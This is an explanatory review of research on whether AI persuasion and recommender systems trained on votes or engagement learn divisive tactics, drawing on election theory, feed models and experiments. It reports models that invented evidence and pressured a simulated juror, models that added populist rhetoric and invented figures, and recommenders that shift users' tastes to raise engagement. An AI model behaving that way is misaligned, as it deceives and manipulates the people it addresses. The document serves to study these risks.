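# Do AI persuasion systems trained on votes or engagement learn divisive tactics?

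## What these systems are trained on, and what counts as divisive

Many AI systems that write, choose or rank public messages are trained on how audiences respond, such as by clicking, sharing, voting or changing their minds. The systems then favour messages like those that got these responses. Campaigns, advertisers and social media companies all have reasons to want such systems. The worry is that hostility towards another group may also get these responses, and that a system could come to favour it without anyone asking for it.

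El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, set up a simple version of this process. A language model receives the biography of a candidate for Congress and writes two short campaign statements for that candidate. Twenty simulated voters, all played by a second language model, read both statements and pick the one that would win their vote. The researchers discard the less popular statement and train the model to write more like the winner. They instruct the model to stay faithful to the biography and to be as compelling as possible. They don't instruct it to attack anyone, but it will tend to pick up any feature that the winning statements tend to share.

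### Attention, choice and opinion

An outcome signal is the audience response that a system learns to increase. There are three broad kinds. Attention signals record small responses to a message, such as clicks, likes, replies, shares and continued watching. On social media these are called engagement. Choice signals record a decision, such as a vote or a purchase. The third kind is a change of opinion, which someone has to measure. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) asked British adults how far they agreed with a political statement, let them talk with an AI model that argued for one side, and then asked again. The persuasive effect was the difference between their final answers and those of a control group that had no such conversation.

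Attention is by far the easiest of these to collect, and it is often used as a proxy for something else. A team at Meta trained a model to write adverts by rewarding it for clicks. Advertisers usually want sales, but purchases were too rare to learn from reliably, as Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues (2025) explain in *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*.

The substitution matters because a result about one signal need not hold for another. *Moral Outrage Predicts the Virality of Petitions for Change on Social Media* (Leach, Formanowicz and colleagues, 2025) covers 24,785 petitions from change.org and nearly 1.3 million posts on X (formerly Twitter) that linked to them. Petitions that people shared with more moral outrage got more likes and reposts (the coefficients were 1.07 and 1.10, where 1 means no relationship) but no more signatures (1.00). Petitions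 shared with more language of common identity, such as "we" and "us", got no more likes, slightly more reposts (1.03) and clearly more signatures (1.10). These are correlations, and signing a petition is not voting. Still, a system trained on the reposts would probably learn a different style from one trained on the signatures, even from the same posts.

*The Politics Attention Makes* (Törnberg, 2026) found that likes tend to reward personal and positive posts, while sharing on X rewards insults and attacks on people's identity, at least for posts without links.

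### Systems that rank, select and write

A recommender ranks what other people have posted. In *A Code-Level Audit of X*, Bekavac and Mayer (2026) used X's released code to trace how it assembles its main feed. The system gathers about 1,700 candidate posts, some from accounts the user follows and some from other accounts. Models predict how the user will engage with each post, filters remove posts that are old, already seen or unsafe, and a last step mixes the rest with advertisements.

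The ranking score is a weighted sum, which Li and Gao (2026), in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, write as S = Σ wₖpₖ, where pₖ is the predicted probability of one kind of action and wₖ is the weight the company gives it. In the 2023 version, a reply had a weight of 13.5, a repost 1 and a like 0.5. Suppose a provocative post has a 2% chance of a reply, a 1% chance of a repost and a 10% chance of a like. It scores 0.27 + 0.01 + 0.05 = 0.33. A more agreeable post, with chances of 0.5%, 3% and 30%, scores about 0.25 and ranks below it. In August 2026, X published new weights that cut the reply weight to 5. If the other two weights stayed the same, the provocative post would now score 0.16 and the agreeable one about 0.21, reversing their order without any change in how readers behave.

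The reply term in that sum gives a furious reply the same value as a grateful one. Bekavac and Mayer found 13 places where the running system depends on models, services, lists or settings that X has not published, so outsiders can read the formula in the released code but can't tell what the prediction models have learned.

A campaign tool chooses among messages that staff have already written, and may also decide who receives which. Commercial advertisers have worked this way on Facebook for years, supplying several texts for the same advert and letting Meta's delivery system show the versions that perform best. If the choice depends on data about a particular person or small group, this is called microtargeting.

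A language model can write the message itself, and Meta already uses one trained on audience response to write adverts. The model, AdLlama, suggests new versions of an advertiser's text. In a ten-week trial with nearly 35,000 advertisers, Jiang and colleagues found that those who had AdLlama got 6.7% more clicks per view than those who had a model trained only to imitate a curated set of adverts.

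### How a system learns from outcomes

Real clicks arrive only after an advert has run, which is too slow for training a model that needs many thousands of attempts. Developers therefore usually first build a reward model, a separate model that predicts the outcome signal from the text of a message. Meta's team used pairs of old adverts that differed only in their wording, and trained the reward model to give a higher score to the text with the higher click rate. They also trained a version to predict the click rate directly, but it was worse at telling similar texts apart.

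The simplest use for a reward model is to choose among drafts. In one experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues had a language model draft at least twelve replies at every turn of a conversation, and sent the participant the one with the highest predicted effect on belief. The model that writes the drafts doesn't change, so all of the optimization pressure comes from the selection.

Rejection fine-tuning, the method used in the election example, changes the model itself. Developers generate several messages, keep the one that the audience prefers and train the model to imitate it. El and Zou had their model write out its reasoning before each statement, then trained it on both the winning statements and the reasoning behind them.

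In reinforcement learning the model writes, receives a score, and adjusts so that high-scoring text becomes more probable, over and over again. AdLlama's training maximized, roughly,

predicted click score − β × (drift from the original model) − α × (length),

where β and α set how strongly each penalty counts. The drift penalty keeps the model's language close to where it started, and the length penalty counters a tendency to write adverts that are too long. Neither has anything directly to do with how the text persuades.

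Outcome-only reinforcement learning bases the reward only on the audience's response. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) had a model play the prosecutor in historical London trials before a simulated juror. The reward was the rise in the juror's belief that the accused was guilty, plus a small bonus for correct formatting. Logical argument and misrepresentation of the evidence were both associated with larger rises in belief. Because the reward does not distinguish between these tactics, training can favour whichever successful one the model comes across most easily.

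### What makes a message divisive

A divisive message casts another social or political group as an enemy, a threat or morally inferior. Gerard, Mendelsohn and Lerman (2026), in *Unifying Models of Intergroup Hostility in Online Discourse*, separate this rhetoric into six parts: drawing a line between "us" and "them", presenting the other group as a threat, blaming it for social problems, expressing contempt for it, denying its full humanity, and calling for harmful treatment of it. Drawing a line is not divisive by itself, since people do it whenever they mention their town or their trade. But in 2.86 million posts from the 2024 US presidential election, the odds of threat language were roughly twenty times higher in posts that drew a line, even after the researchers allowed for the other four parts. The parts are also hard to label consistently. Two trained readers who labelled a sample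 of the posts reached an average agreement of 0.64, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

A message counts as divisive only if it targets a group. Saying that everyone who votes for a candidate hates the country is divisive, whereas attacking the candidate's voting record is ordinary politics. A message can be divisive even when its accusation is justified, as it may well be when a minority describes its persecutors as a threat.

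Divisive messages are often also false or rude, but a message can be either without being divisive. "The new bridge won't cost this town a penny" may be a lie, but it doesn't turn people against each other. "This bus timetable is a bloody disgrace" is rude, but it criticises a timetable rather than a group of people. Hostility towards a group can also avoid overtly toxic language, as Gerard and colleagues point out, so a filter for abuse could easily miss it.

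Emotional messages are harder to tell apart from divisive ones, since both can express anger. An example is "My father spent eleven hours on a trolley in a corridor, and I am still furious. Vote for the new hospital." This message is angry but not divisive, because the anger isn't aimed at a group. *Outgroup Animosity Has Risen for Politicians* (2023) made the same distinction when classifying online comments. It counted dislike or distrust only when it was aimed at the political group in question, and ignored the comment's general mood.

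Most advocacy is one-sided, but most of it isn't divisive. For example, "The levy pays for Sunday opening and a homework club, so vote yes for the library" is one-sided because it leaves out what the levy costs. The models in the British experiments all argued for an assigned position, and they were most persuasive when instructed to supply facts and evidence.

In an identity appeal, the speaker asks for support because of the group the listener belongs to: "Nurses, you know what a night shift does to a person. Come to Thursday's meeting." This appeal is not divisive, but it would be if the speaker went on to call hospital managers parasites.

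A message can pass all these tests for good manners and still be divisive. For example, a leaflet might say, "Most of last year's burglaries took place in the streets where the newcomers live. We wish them well, but people of that kind are a danger to our children." The burglary claim might be accurate, and the tone is civil.

Populist rhetoric, which sets a virtuous people against a corrupt or dangerous elite or outside group, overlaps heavily with divisive messages, though the extent depends on the measure. El and Zou used an automated check for charged language such as "take back" or "the system is broken". It could flag a candidate who was only complaining that the planning office's computer system is broken. A higher score is therefore a reason to look for divisive messages, but it does not establish that there are any.

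### From divisive messages to a divided audience

A divisive message may not affect how its readers feel. To check, researchers usually measure affective polarization, the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own political side and towards the other. Its two parts are love for one's own side and hate for the other, as in the title of *In-Group Love, Out-Group Hate* (2024). Affective polarization is distinct from disagreement about policy, since two people can want the same tax rate and still detest each other's party.

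Researchers usually measure partisan animosity with the feeling thermometer, a survey question that asks people to rate a party, or its supporters, from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). The gap is a person's rating of their own side minus their rating of the other. In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026), the average gap at the start was 53.4 degrees for Democrats and 45.1 for Republicans. Democrats rated their own side at about 76, so they rated Republicans at about 23. The gap can also shrink because people cool towards their own party without warming to the other, so some studies prefer to report only warmth towards the other side.

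The claim that training on outcomes makes AI systems divisive depends on three conditions. First, divisive messages must score higher on the outcome signal than the alternatives. Second, the system must be able to find them, which is easier for some systems than for others. A recommender can promote only what somebody has posted, and a system that chooses among twelve drafts can pick a divisive one only if at least one draft is divisive, but reinforcement learning can make an initially rare tactic common. Third, the messages must make the audience more hostile.

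Posts can make people more hostile without drawing more engagement than other political posts. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, reordered the X feeds of volunteers for a week during the 2024 US election campaign. They looked for posts that combined several warning signs from a list of eight, including animosity towards the other party, opposition to bipartisanship and support for undemocratic practices. People who saw more of these posts ended up 2.48 degrees colder towards the other party than a control group, and people who saw fewer ended up 2.11 degrees warmer. Feeds commonly use engagement as a signal, but these posts drew no more of it than moderate political posts did. Political posts of all kinds did draw more engagement than non-political ones, so a feed that learns from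 engagement might still show people more hostility by showing them more politics.

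## Theory: when success with an audience favours divisive messages

Whether training on votes or engagement makes messages more divisive depends mainly on how often a divisive message beats a non-divisive one with the audience whose responses are used for training. Theory can show how much a small advantage for divisive messages matters and when to expect one, but it can't establish how often they win.

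### How selection changes the mix

Take rejection fine-tuning with two drafts in each round, as in El and Zou's experiment. Let p be the share of the model's drafts that are divisive, and let w be the probability that a divisive draft beats a non-divisive one. With probability p², both drafts are divisive and a divisive one wins whatever the audience thinks. With probability 2p(1 − p) there is one of each, and the divisive draft wins with probability w. So the divisive share of the winners is p² + 2p(1 − p)w. If the model copies the winners perfectly, this is also the new share of its drafts, and the change in one round is

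2p(1 − p)(w − ½).

Suppose a quarter of the drafts are divisive and they win 55% of their contests with other drafts. One round of training raises their share to 26.9%, and ten rounds raise it to about 47% if the win rate stays the same. With a win rate of 45%, ten rounds would cut the share to about 11%. At 50%, the share stays the same on average, because the method itself does not favour either kind of draft.

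The speed of the change also depends on how many drafts are divisive at the start. If only 1% are, the first round raises that share by a tenth of a percentage point, and it takes nearly fifty rounds to reach one half.

Judging drafts by a panel's majority vote amplifies small preferences. If each of twenty voters independently has a 55% chance of preferring the divisive draft, the majority will prefer it about 67% of the time, counting ties as half. The w in the formula is then the panel's 67%. El and Zou used panels of this size, but the same language model played all twenty voters, so their votes are unlikely to be independent.

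In practice, w will drift as readers tire of threats or as competing drafts improve, and models copy imperfectly. The formula therefore predicts the direction of change better than its speed.

Reinforcement learning with a penalty for drifting from the original model has a similar formula. Let b be the strength of the penalty (β in the AdLlama formula). If training fully succeeds, it multiplies each message's original probability by exp(reward/b), then rescales the probabilities to add up to one. If divisive messages receive d more reward than others, and rewards are otherwise distributed the same way in both groups, training multiplies the odds of a divisive message by exp(d/b).

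A share of 25% means odds of 1 to 3. If d equals b, the odds rise by a factor of 2.7 and the share becomes 48%. If d is five times b, the factor is 148, which takes a tactic from 1% of messages to 60%. A stronger drift penalty makes the change smaller but can't reverse it. To reverse it, developers have to change d, for example by penalizing particular tactics.

Both formulas follow from their assumptions, but the claim that w exceeds one half, or that d is positive, is a conjecture until someone measures it for a given audience and signal. It might be true because threats hold attention better than promises, or because divisive drafts happen to be more vivid or more specific. Theories of elections offer further reasons to expect it, and some reasons to expect the opposite.

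### Competition for the middle

The classic theory of elections implies that hostile messages should usually fail. In the median-voter argument, which goes back to the economists Harold Hotelling and Anthony Downs, two candidates compete on a single issue, everybody votes, and each voter picks the closer candidate. If voters are ordered from left to right, the candidate closer to the middle voter wins a majority, so both candidates move towards the middle. A message that excites one candidate's wing wins no extra votes there, because those voters already supported that candidate, and it may lose votes in the centre.

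Glaeser, Ponzetto and Shapiro (2005), in *Strategic Extremism*, showed that this argument fails when two conditions hold. First, the candidate must gain by exciting supporters, because some might otherwise not vote or because they can give money. Second, the extreme position must rouse the candidate's own side more than it rouses the other side. In their model, the second condition holds because supporters are more likely than opponents to hear what the candidate is offering.

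In a hypothetical electorate, a candidate has 40 supporters and 40 opponents, another 20 voters are undecided, and not everyone will vote. A hostile message brings four more supporters to the polls. It also moves one undecided voter from the candidate to the rival, which cuts the candidate's margin by two, and provokes two more opponents into voting. The net change in the margin is 4 − 2 − 2 = 0. If the campaign can hide the message from opponents, the margin improves by two, and if it can hide it from undecided voters as well, the margin improves by four.

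The choice of outcome signal can favour a divisive message, just as hiding the message can. When this message is public, four supporters join the candidate and one undecided voter leaves, a net gain of three votes. The rival also gains three, so the margin doesn't change. A system rewarded for the candidate's total, rather than the margin, would learn to send the message.

The make-up of the test audience matters for the same reason. Suppose that supporters prefer the divisive draft 70% of the time, undecided voters 40% and opponents 20%. If one reader drawn at random from this electorate judges each pair, w is 0.44 and training removes divisive messages. But training makes them more common if the campaign tests its drafts only on supporters, because w is then 0.7.

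Glaeser and colleagues proved a more general result. A party with followers adopts the median voter's position only if its followers are no better informed about its platform than other people, or if their average view matches that of the whole electorate. When citizens choose which party to follow, each party's distance from the centre is

D × (a − c)/(a + c),

where D is the average distance of voters' own views from the centre, a is the chance that a follower sees the platform and c is the chance that anyone else does. If 60% of followers see it and 40% of others do, the party moves a fifth of the distance D. If nobody else sees it, the party moves the whole distance and takes up the average view of its own followers. The more people who always vote, the smaller these distances become, because there is less turnout to gain.

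The parties end up no better off, because voters correctly guess what each party is telling its followers and both parties still have an even chance of winning. The average voter gets worse policies. Each party would do better if it could give up its private channel, but while it has one, it always has an incentive to use it. Two campaigns that each train a system on their own supporters could end up in the same position.

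These theorems are about policy positions, and a firm position on abortion is not a divisive message. They apply to divisive messages only if hostility also excites supporters and offends everyone else. There is some evidence for the model as applied to policy positions. It implies that religion should divide politics most where about half the population attends services regularly, because attendees aren't worth courting if they are few, and they resemble the whole country if they are very numerous. In surveys from dozens of countries, Glaeser and colleagues found the strongest links between religious belief and right-wing identity where 30% to 60% of people attended at least monthly.

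They also proposed a way to tell strategy from conviction. Strategic politicians should be more extreme in their messages than in their policies, while sincere extremists should be more extreme in their policies. American party platforms moved far apart on abortion, but from 1970 to 2000 there were about as many abortions per 1,000 live births under Democratic presidents (313) as under Republican ones (294). The platforms sounded alike on tax, but tax took about 11% of GDP under Democrats and 10% under Republicans, a statistically significant difference. These figures fit strategy on abortion and conviction on tax, although presidents have limited control over either abortion rates or tax revenue.

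### Hatred as a campaign tool

*The Political Economy of Hatred* (Glaeser, 2004) models hostility towards a minority. In the model, politicians with fixed policies on tax and benefits can pay to spread a false story that the minority is dangerous. Voters know that politicians sometimes lie, but they can't tell a false story from a true one without spending time or effort checking it.

Even a suspicious voter will then become more afraid. Suppose people think there is a 10% chance that the minority is dangerous, and a 30% chance that a politician will invent a story if it is harmless. After hearing the story, a voter who reasons correctly will put the chance of danger at 0.1/(0.1 + 0.3 × 0.9), or about 27%. Checking the story would spare the voter some needless precautions, such as avoiding the minority's shops. It would also lead to a better vote, but a single vote almost never decides an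 election, so few people will check for that reason alone. People who do business with the minority have more reason to check.

In Glaeser's model, the candidate whose policies would leave a minority poorer gains from hatred of that minority. Opponents of redistribution therefore gain by stirring up hatred of a poor minority, and its advocates by stirring up hatred of a rich one. Hatred changes the votes of people with middling incomes, since the very rich and the very poor have too much money at stake to switch. The theorems also imply more hatred when stories about the minority are easy to spread, when they are hard to check, and when the minority has little voting power. Automated drafting and testing would make such stories easier to produce, but the same tools could make them easier to check. Glaeser reached a similarly mixed conclusion about earlier improvements in communication.

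Glaeser applied the model to the American South, drawing on the historian C. Vann Woodward. In the late nineteenth century the Populists sought the votes of black farmers and proposed redistribution that would have helped them. Wealthy conservatives responded with stories of black crime. After 1900 the Populists adopted anti-black policies themselves. The stories could then no longer discredit any party's programme, and they became less common. The model fits this history, but this is weak evidence for it because Glaeser built the model with such cases in mind.

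In *Economic Interests, Worldviews, and Identities*, Ash, Mukand and Rodrik (2021) describe a related process in which politicians discover narratives and cues that change voters' beliefs about their own identities. A system that writes thousands of drafts and keeps the successful ones could discover such narratives and cues automatically.

Spreading hatred can also backfire. In an extension of Glaeser's model, the rival can pay to portray the politician who spread the story as a danger. The cheaper this is, the less attractive the original story becomes. Glaeser gives the example of Bull Connor, the Alabama official who turned hoses and dogs on civil rights marchers. Pictures of him greatly damaged the segregationist cause in the North. This defence works on people who know the story is false but has little effect on those who already believe it, so it weakens as hatred spreads.

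Audiences may punish hostility even when no rival prompts them to. *If we don't like polarizing politicians, why do we get them?* (Grossmann, 2025) is an interview with Mia Costa of Dartmouth College, who finds that partisan attacks bring politicians viral posts, television appearances and donations. She also finds that most Americans dislike these attacks, and that politicians who avoid them do better in elections and in passing laws. If she is right, w could be above one half for a system trained on shares or donations, but below one half for one trained on the votes of the whole electorate.

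Campaigns' television adverts are consistent with this. In the Niskanen Center's *How media incentives stoked the culture war*, Shakked Noy describes a large collection of American campaign adverts from broadcast television, which overwhelmingly concern jobs, local growth and middle-class tax cuts, with very little on hot-button issues. Broadcast television reaches supporters, opponents and undecided voters, so both the median-voter argument and strategic extremism predict moderate adverts there, but the two theories differ on what campaigns send in private.

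### Clicks that people regret

On a feed, the audience chooses by clicking and scrolling, often without much thought. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) model a user with two sets of preferences. An impulsive self continues to the next item whenever the current one appeals to it. A reflective self wants to stop at some point, but decides only when the current item doesn't appeal to the impulsive self. The reflective self also decides whether to open the app at all, and its interests count as the user's welfare.

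Let v be the average value of an item to the reflective self, and let each item also cost one unit of time. Let q be the chance, after each item, that the reflective self still wants more, and m the chance that an item hooks the impulsive self. Then

- average session length = 1/(1 − q) + m/(1 − m)
- average benefit to the user = (v − 1)/(1 − q) − m/(1 − m).

The second term is the time people spend scrolling after they would rather have stopped. It adds to the session length and reduces the benefit by the same amount.

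For example, let v be 3 and q be 0.8. With no impulsive appeal, a session lasts 5 items and brings a benefit of 10. If m rises to 0.9, the session lasts 14 items and the benefit falls to 1. At about 0.91, the session reaches 15 items and the benefit reaches zero. Any further increase makes the benefit negative, and the user quits altogether. A company that measures only session length would see every increase in m up to that point as an improvement.

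However, if the company raises q instead, sessions get longer and users are better off, provided that v is above 1. Kleinberg and colleagues proved that when the most engaging content isn't the best for the user, it must either be more compulsive or hold people for longer while giving them less per item. They also proved that maximizing engagement comes close to maximizing welfare if nothing on offer is very compulsive and all of it has roughly equal value. A company can't tell from session lengths alone which situation it is in, so it could make this mistake even if it cares only about its users' welfare.

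Hostility doesn't appear in any of these theorems, so applying them here requires adding the conjecture that divisive posts appeal more to the impulsive self than to the reflective one. That conjecture doesn't hold for people who, on reflection, enjoy political fights and would choose to see more of them.

### Audiences that the system can change

So far the audience's tastes have stayed fixed while the messages changed, but a recommender that serves the same people every day could also gain by changing its audience. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) point out that a system scored on how well it predicts clicks can improve its score by making better predictions or by making its users more predictable, either by altering their interests or by driving away those who are hard to predict.

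The incentive to provoke users depends on how far ahead the reward extends. Suppose a left-wing user clicks on 40% of left-wing posts and 10% of right-wing posts. Thirty left-wing posts will earn 12 clicks on average. Suppose also that seeing eight right-wing posts would annoy the user enough to raise the left-wing click rate to 70%. Showing those eight first and then 22 left-wing posts would earn 0.8 + 15.4, or about 16 clicks. A system rewarded only for the next click would never do this, because each right-wing post earns 0.3 fewer clicks on average than a left-wing post would at that point.

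Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, simulated almost exactly this case. Their recommender chose among left-wing, centrist and right-wing sources for thirty rounds. It learned to identify a user's side, show mostly posts from the opposing side, and then switch to the user's own side for about the second half of the session. It didn't change the centrist user's tastes because it had no way to do so.

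Kasirzadeh and Evans built into their simulation the rule that opposing posts polarize people, citing experiments on social media users. The simulation shows that a standard learning method can find and exploit such a rule. Exploiting it wasn't necessary for a good score, since a crude policy that recommended at random for ten rounds and then stuck to the best source scored about as well. Kasirzadeh and Evans also argue formally that a system has an incentive to change people's opinions whenever its recommendations can do so in ways that raise later engagement. They add that a system with this incentive won't necessarily learn to act on it.

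Krueger and colleagues found that training a system only to win the next click can fail to stop it from learning tactics that raise its later scores. They trained several learners side by side, rewarding each only for immediate results, and regularly replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best. In simple tests, the learners began to give up immediate reward for later gains, because the replacement step favoured those whose earlier actions had improved their later scores. In a simulated news service, the same procedure made users' interests and the mix of users change faster. As before, the researchers had designed the simulation so that the system could change its users. A company that keeps whichever version of its feed has the best monthly figures may be doing something similar to the replacement step.

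Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, simulated users whose tastes followed an existing model of preference change. A recommender trained for long-term engagement pushed users' tastes towards a single point, and one trained only for immediate engagement did so less. Penalizing shifts that differed from those under random recommendations reduced the effect while still producing engagement. The researchers noted that nobody had yet measured how much harmful influence of this kind occurs in practice.

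Defining a target that rules out such influence is also hard. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) compares eight definitions of what a system should aim for when it can change what people want. Each either may fail to prevent undesirable influence or is too cautious to be practical.

Even if feeds change their users, they need not make them hostile. It might be easier to turn everyone into a fan of cookery videos. Changing users would lead to division only if partisans were easier to satisfy than other people, which remains a conjecture.

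### Telling the explanations apart

The selection formula is the easiest to test. Before training, researchers can ask the intended audience to compare divisive and non-divisive drafts. The share of divisive messages should rise with training if the divisive drafts win more than half of these comparisons, and fall if they win less than half. If the share rises even though the divisive drafts mostly lost, that would mean the model had picked up divisiveness in some other way, perhaps along with a different feature of the winning drafts.

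If divisive messages succeed mainly because of turnout, they should do best when the signal counts donations or votes from supporters and when opponents can't see the messages. Their advantage should shrink when everyone in a mixed audience has to choose. In El and Zou's set-up, every simulated voter chose between two statements for the same candidate. Nobody could abstain and there was no rival to provoke, so turnout can't explain any increase in divisive messages there.

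The median-voter argument implies that training on a representative electorate should remove divisive messages if those messages put off voters in the middle. If backlash is what restrains campaigns, hostile messages should become less useful to them once rivals can find and publicize those messages.

Glaeser's model predicts that hostile messages will target groups that would gain from the rival's policies and that the audience seldom deals with. It also predicts that these messages will have less effect when the audience can easily check their claims. If threats work simply by attracting attention, the target's economic position should matter much less.

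On a feed, people may click on divisive posts that they would not choose on reflection. If divisive posts appeal mainly to impulse, a system trained on clicks should show more of them than one trained on what people say they want to see. If both show the same number, the audience probably wants them.

A system that gains by changing its users should show posts that get fewer clicks now but make up the loss later. Its users' tastes should also move away from those of similar people who saw a random selection of posts. If a system trained and selected only on immediate clicks promotes just as much hostility, the incentive to change users isn't needed to explain the hostility.

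## Language models trained to win over simulated audiences

The selection formula depends on how often a divisive draft beats a non-divisive one, which only an experiment can establish. The cheapest experiments use simulated audiences, in which language models play the voters, jurors or users. Models trained for simulated votes used slightly more populist rhetoric, and models trained to change a simulated juror's mind invented far more evidence. Researchers did not count divisive messages directly in any of these experiments, so the relevance of the results depends on how closely what they did count resembles hostility between groups.

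### Training for votes

El and Zou, who presented their work at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, came closest to a direct test. They trained two small open models, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, using 1,024 biographies of real congressional candidates from a public database, and used another 1,024 for testing. OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini played all twenty voters, each with a different persona, who wrote down their thoughts on two statements before voting.

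To train models on the voters' responses, the researchers compared rejection fine-tuning with a method they call text feedback, which also trains the model to predict what each of the twenty voters wrote. A vote shows only which statement won, whereas a voter might write that they liked the line about small businesses and found the ending pompous. Each training run took an hour or two on a single processor, so almost any campaign could afford one.

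After training, each model wrote statements for the test candidates, and the simulated voters compared them with statements from the untrained version of the same model. GPT-4o, a larger model, then checked the statements separately for populist rhetoric and for "disinformation", which in this task meant any number or statistic that wasn't in the biography.

| Model | Win rate against the untrained version | Statements with populist rhetoric | Statements with invented figures |
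|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, untrained | – | 26.7% | 5.7% |
| Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | 52.4% | 30.0% | 7.0% |
| Qwen, text feedback | 53.0% | 29.9% | 7.2% |
| Llama, untrained | – | 23.0% | 5.1% |
| Llama, rejection fine-tuning | 54.2% | 24.5% | 6.4% |
| Llama, text feedback | 54.9% | 25.0% | 6.4% |

Populist rhetoric increased slightly in all four trained models. Out of 1,024 statements, Qwen used it in 33 or 34 more than before training, and Llama in 15 to 20 more. Invented figures appeared in 13 to 16 more statements.

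The headline figures in El and Zou's abstract make the effect look larger and neater than it is. The abstract reports that a 4.9% gain in vote share came with 12.5% more populist rhetoric and 22.3% more disinformation, but these numbers come from different models. The vote gain is for Llama trained with text feedback, whose populist rhetoric rose by 8.5%. The other two figures are for Qwen trained with rejection fine-tuning, which gained only 2.4 points. The 4.9% gain also measures head-to-head wins, not a share of the vote in an election. The trained model's statements beat the untrained model's 54.9% of the time, where 50% would be a tie. If two rival campaigns both trained their models, most of this advantage would cancel out, but the extra populist rhetoric would remain. El and Zou call the result "Moloch's Bargain" after this kind of race to the bottom.

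They also found that success and misbehaviour rose together in eight of ten combinations of model and probe. Each correlation is based on only three data points, one from the untrained version of the model and two from trained versions. In the election results, the relationship is weak. Llama gained more votes than Qwen with a smaller rise in populist rhetoric, and text feedback won Qwen more votes than rejection fine-tuning did, with slightly less populist rhetoric.

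If the models copied the winning drafts perfectly, the selection formula and the results for rejection fine-tuning imply that voters preferred populist drafts to other drafts roughly 58% of the time for Qwen and 54% for Llama. A 58% win rate would account for only about 0.3 of the 2.4 points that Qwen gained, because so few statements changed, so the rest must have come from other improvements.

El and Zou knew which drafts had won, but they did not publish the win rate of populist drafts, which would have shown directly whether the voters preferred them. They also had no comparison model trained on randomly chosen drafts. Any fine-tuning can shift a model's style a little, so some of the change may not be due to the voters' choices.

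One example is clearly divisive. The untrained model introduced a candidate as a father of three and a "powerful defender of our Constitution". After training, it described the candidate as opposing "the radical progressive left's assault on our Constitution", which presents a political group as a threat. Models trained with each of the two methods used this exact phrase, so it probably came from the candidate's biography. If so, the models had learned to emphasize an attack the candidate was already making. That would still make a campaign more hostile, but it is a smaller step than inventing a new attack.

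### A second audience

El and Zou repeated the experiment with different simulated voters. The first twenty personas had short life stories, while the new ones had only an age, sex, education level, income level and a home in the city or the country. Populist rhetoric rose again in all four trained models, by 19.3% on average. The average change in disinformation in the election task was 0.0%. El and Zou suggest that populist language appeals to most kinds of people, but that invented figures may work only on voters with particular experiences or views.

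Populist rhetoric rose more with the second audience partly because it started from a lower level. Text feedback took Llama from 23.0% to 25.0% with the first audience and from 20.9% to 24.4% with the second. The relative rise was about twice as large with the second audience, although the final level was slightly lower.

These starting points should have been almost identical, because neither audience could have influenced an untrained model. But untrained Llama's two scores differ by 2.1 points, slightly more than the gain from text feedback with the first audience. Untrained Qwen invented figures in 5.7% of its statements in the first experiment and about 6.6% in the second, which accounts for most of the headline rise to 7.0%.

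The sizes of these effects are therefore very uncertain. The evidence that populist rhetoric increased is more convincing, because every trained version of each model scored higher than the untrained model did in either experiment. The evidence that training for votes increases invented figures is much weaker.

### Voters without a party

The simulated electorate was unusual. The personas in the first audience include Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz* and a bitter actor from the film *Galaxy Quest*, and neither life story mentions how the character votes. The profiles in the second audience left out party, race and state, and their ages were spread evenly from 16 to 70.

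The main theories of divisive campaigning concern differences between supporters, opponents and undecided voters, and this experiment can't separate those groups. An attack on the progressive left might have pleased conservatives and angered progressives, or it might have sounded more decisive to everyone. Since nobody could abstain, the models also couldn't learn whether a message brings supporters to the polls or provokes opponents into voting.

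El and Zou also trained models to write posts about news stories that simulated users would like. For this task, they checked the posts only for invented figures and for encouragement of dangerous or illegal behaviour, so the results don't show whether training on engagement makes messages divisive. With text feedback, the share of Qwen's posts containing invented figures rose from 1.7% to 4.8%, while Llama's fell from 7.8% to 5.5%. In one example, a trained model changed the death toll of a bombing from at least 78 to 80, a factual error that doesn't make the post any more hostile to a group.

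Nobody appears to have repeated the election experiment with real voters or with a much larger model. El and Zou could not run it on gpt-4o-mini because OpenAI blocks fine-tuning on election content.

### A prosecutor and a stubborn juror

Wei and colleagues found much larger changes when they trained their simulated prosecutors by outcome-only reinforcement learning. The cases came from the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court, between 1674 and 1913. Each had a fixed list of evidence, which makes invented evidence easier to spot than in an open debate. After each of the prosecutor's three turns, a larger language model acting as the juror gave its probability that the accused was guilty. A neutral juror started at 50% and a stubborn one at 10%. The researchers trained two small models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, on 1,121 cases and tested them on another 100.

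Training made both models much more persuasive. Before it, the smaller model raised the stubborn juror's belief in guilt by 49 percentage points on average, and the larger one by 37. After a hundred training steps, both raised it by 86 points, leaving the initially sceptical juror about 96% sure of guilt.

The prosecutors also invented more claims after training, going from about one per case to more than six when facing the stubborn juror. The smaller model invented at least one claim in 73% of cases after training against the neutral juror, and in nearly all cases after training against the stubborn one. This suggests that a sceptical audience won't necessarily make a persuader more honest. If honest arguments barely move the audience, exaggeration may be the easiest way to earn more reward.

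In one case from London before the First World War, two men were accused of stealing a sailor's bag of clothes. The trained prosecutor told the juror about a handwritten note that was not in the evidence and about surveillance video from the pub, although the technology did not yet exist.

The prosecutors also put more pressure on the juror. They used phrases such as "I urge you to update your belief" and said the evidence raised the probability of guilt above 90%. Wei and colleagues call this belief coercion, because the speaker dictates what the listener should conclude. These habits carried over to two tasks the models had not been trained on, persuading a buyer to view a house and persuading a patient to improve their diet. There too, the trained models invented substantially more claims.

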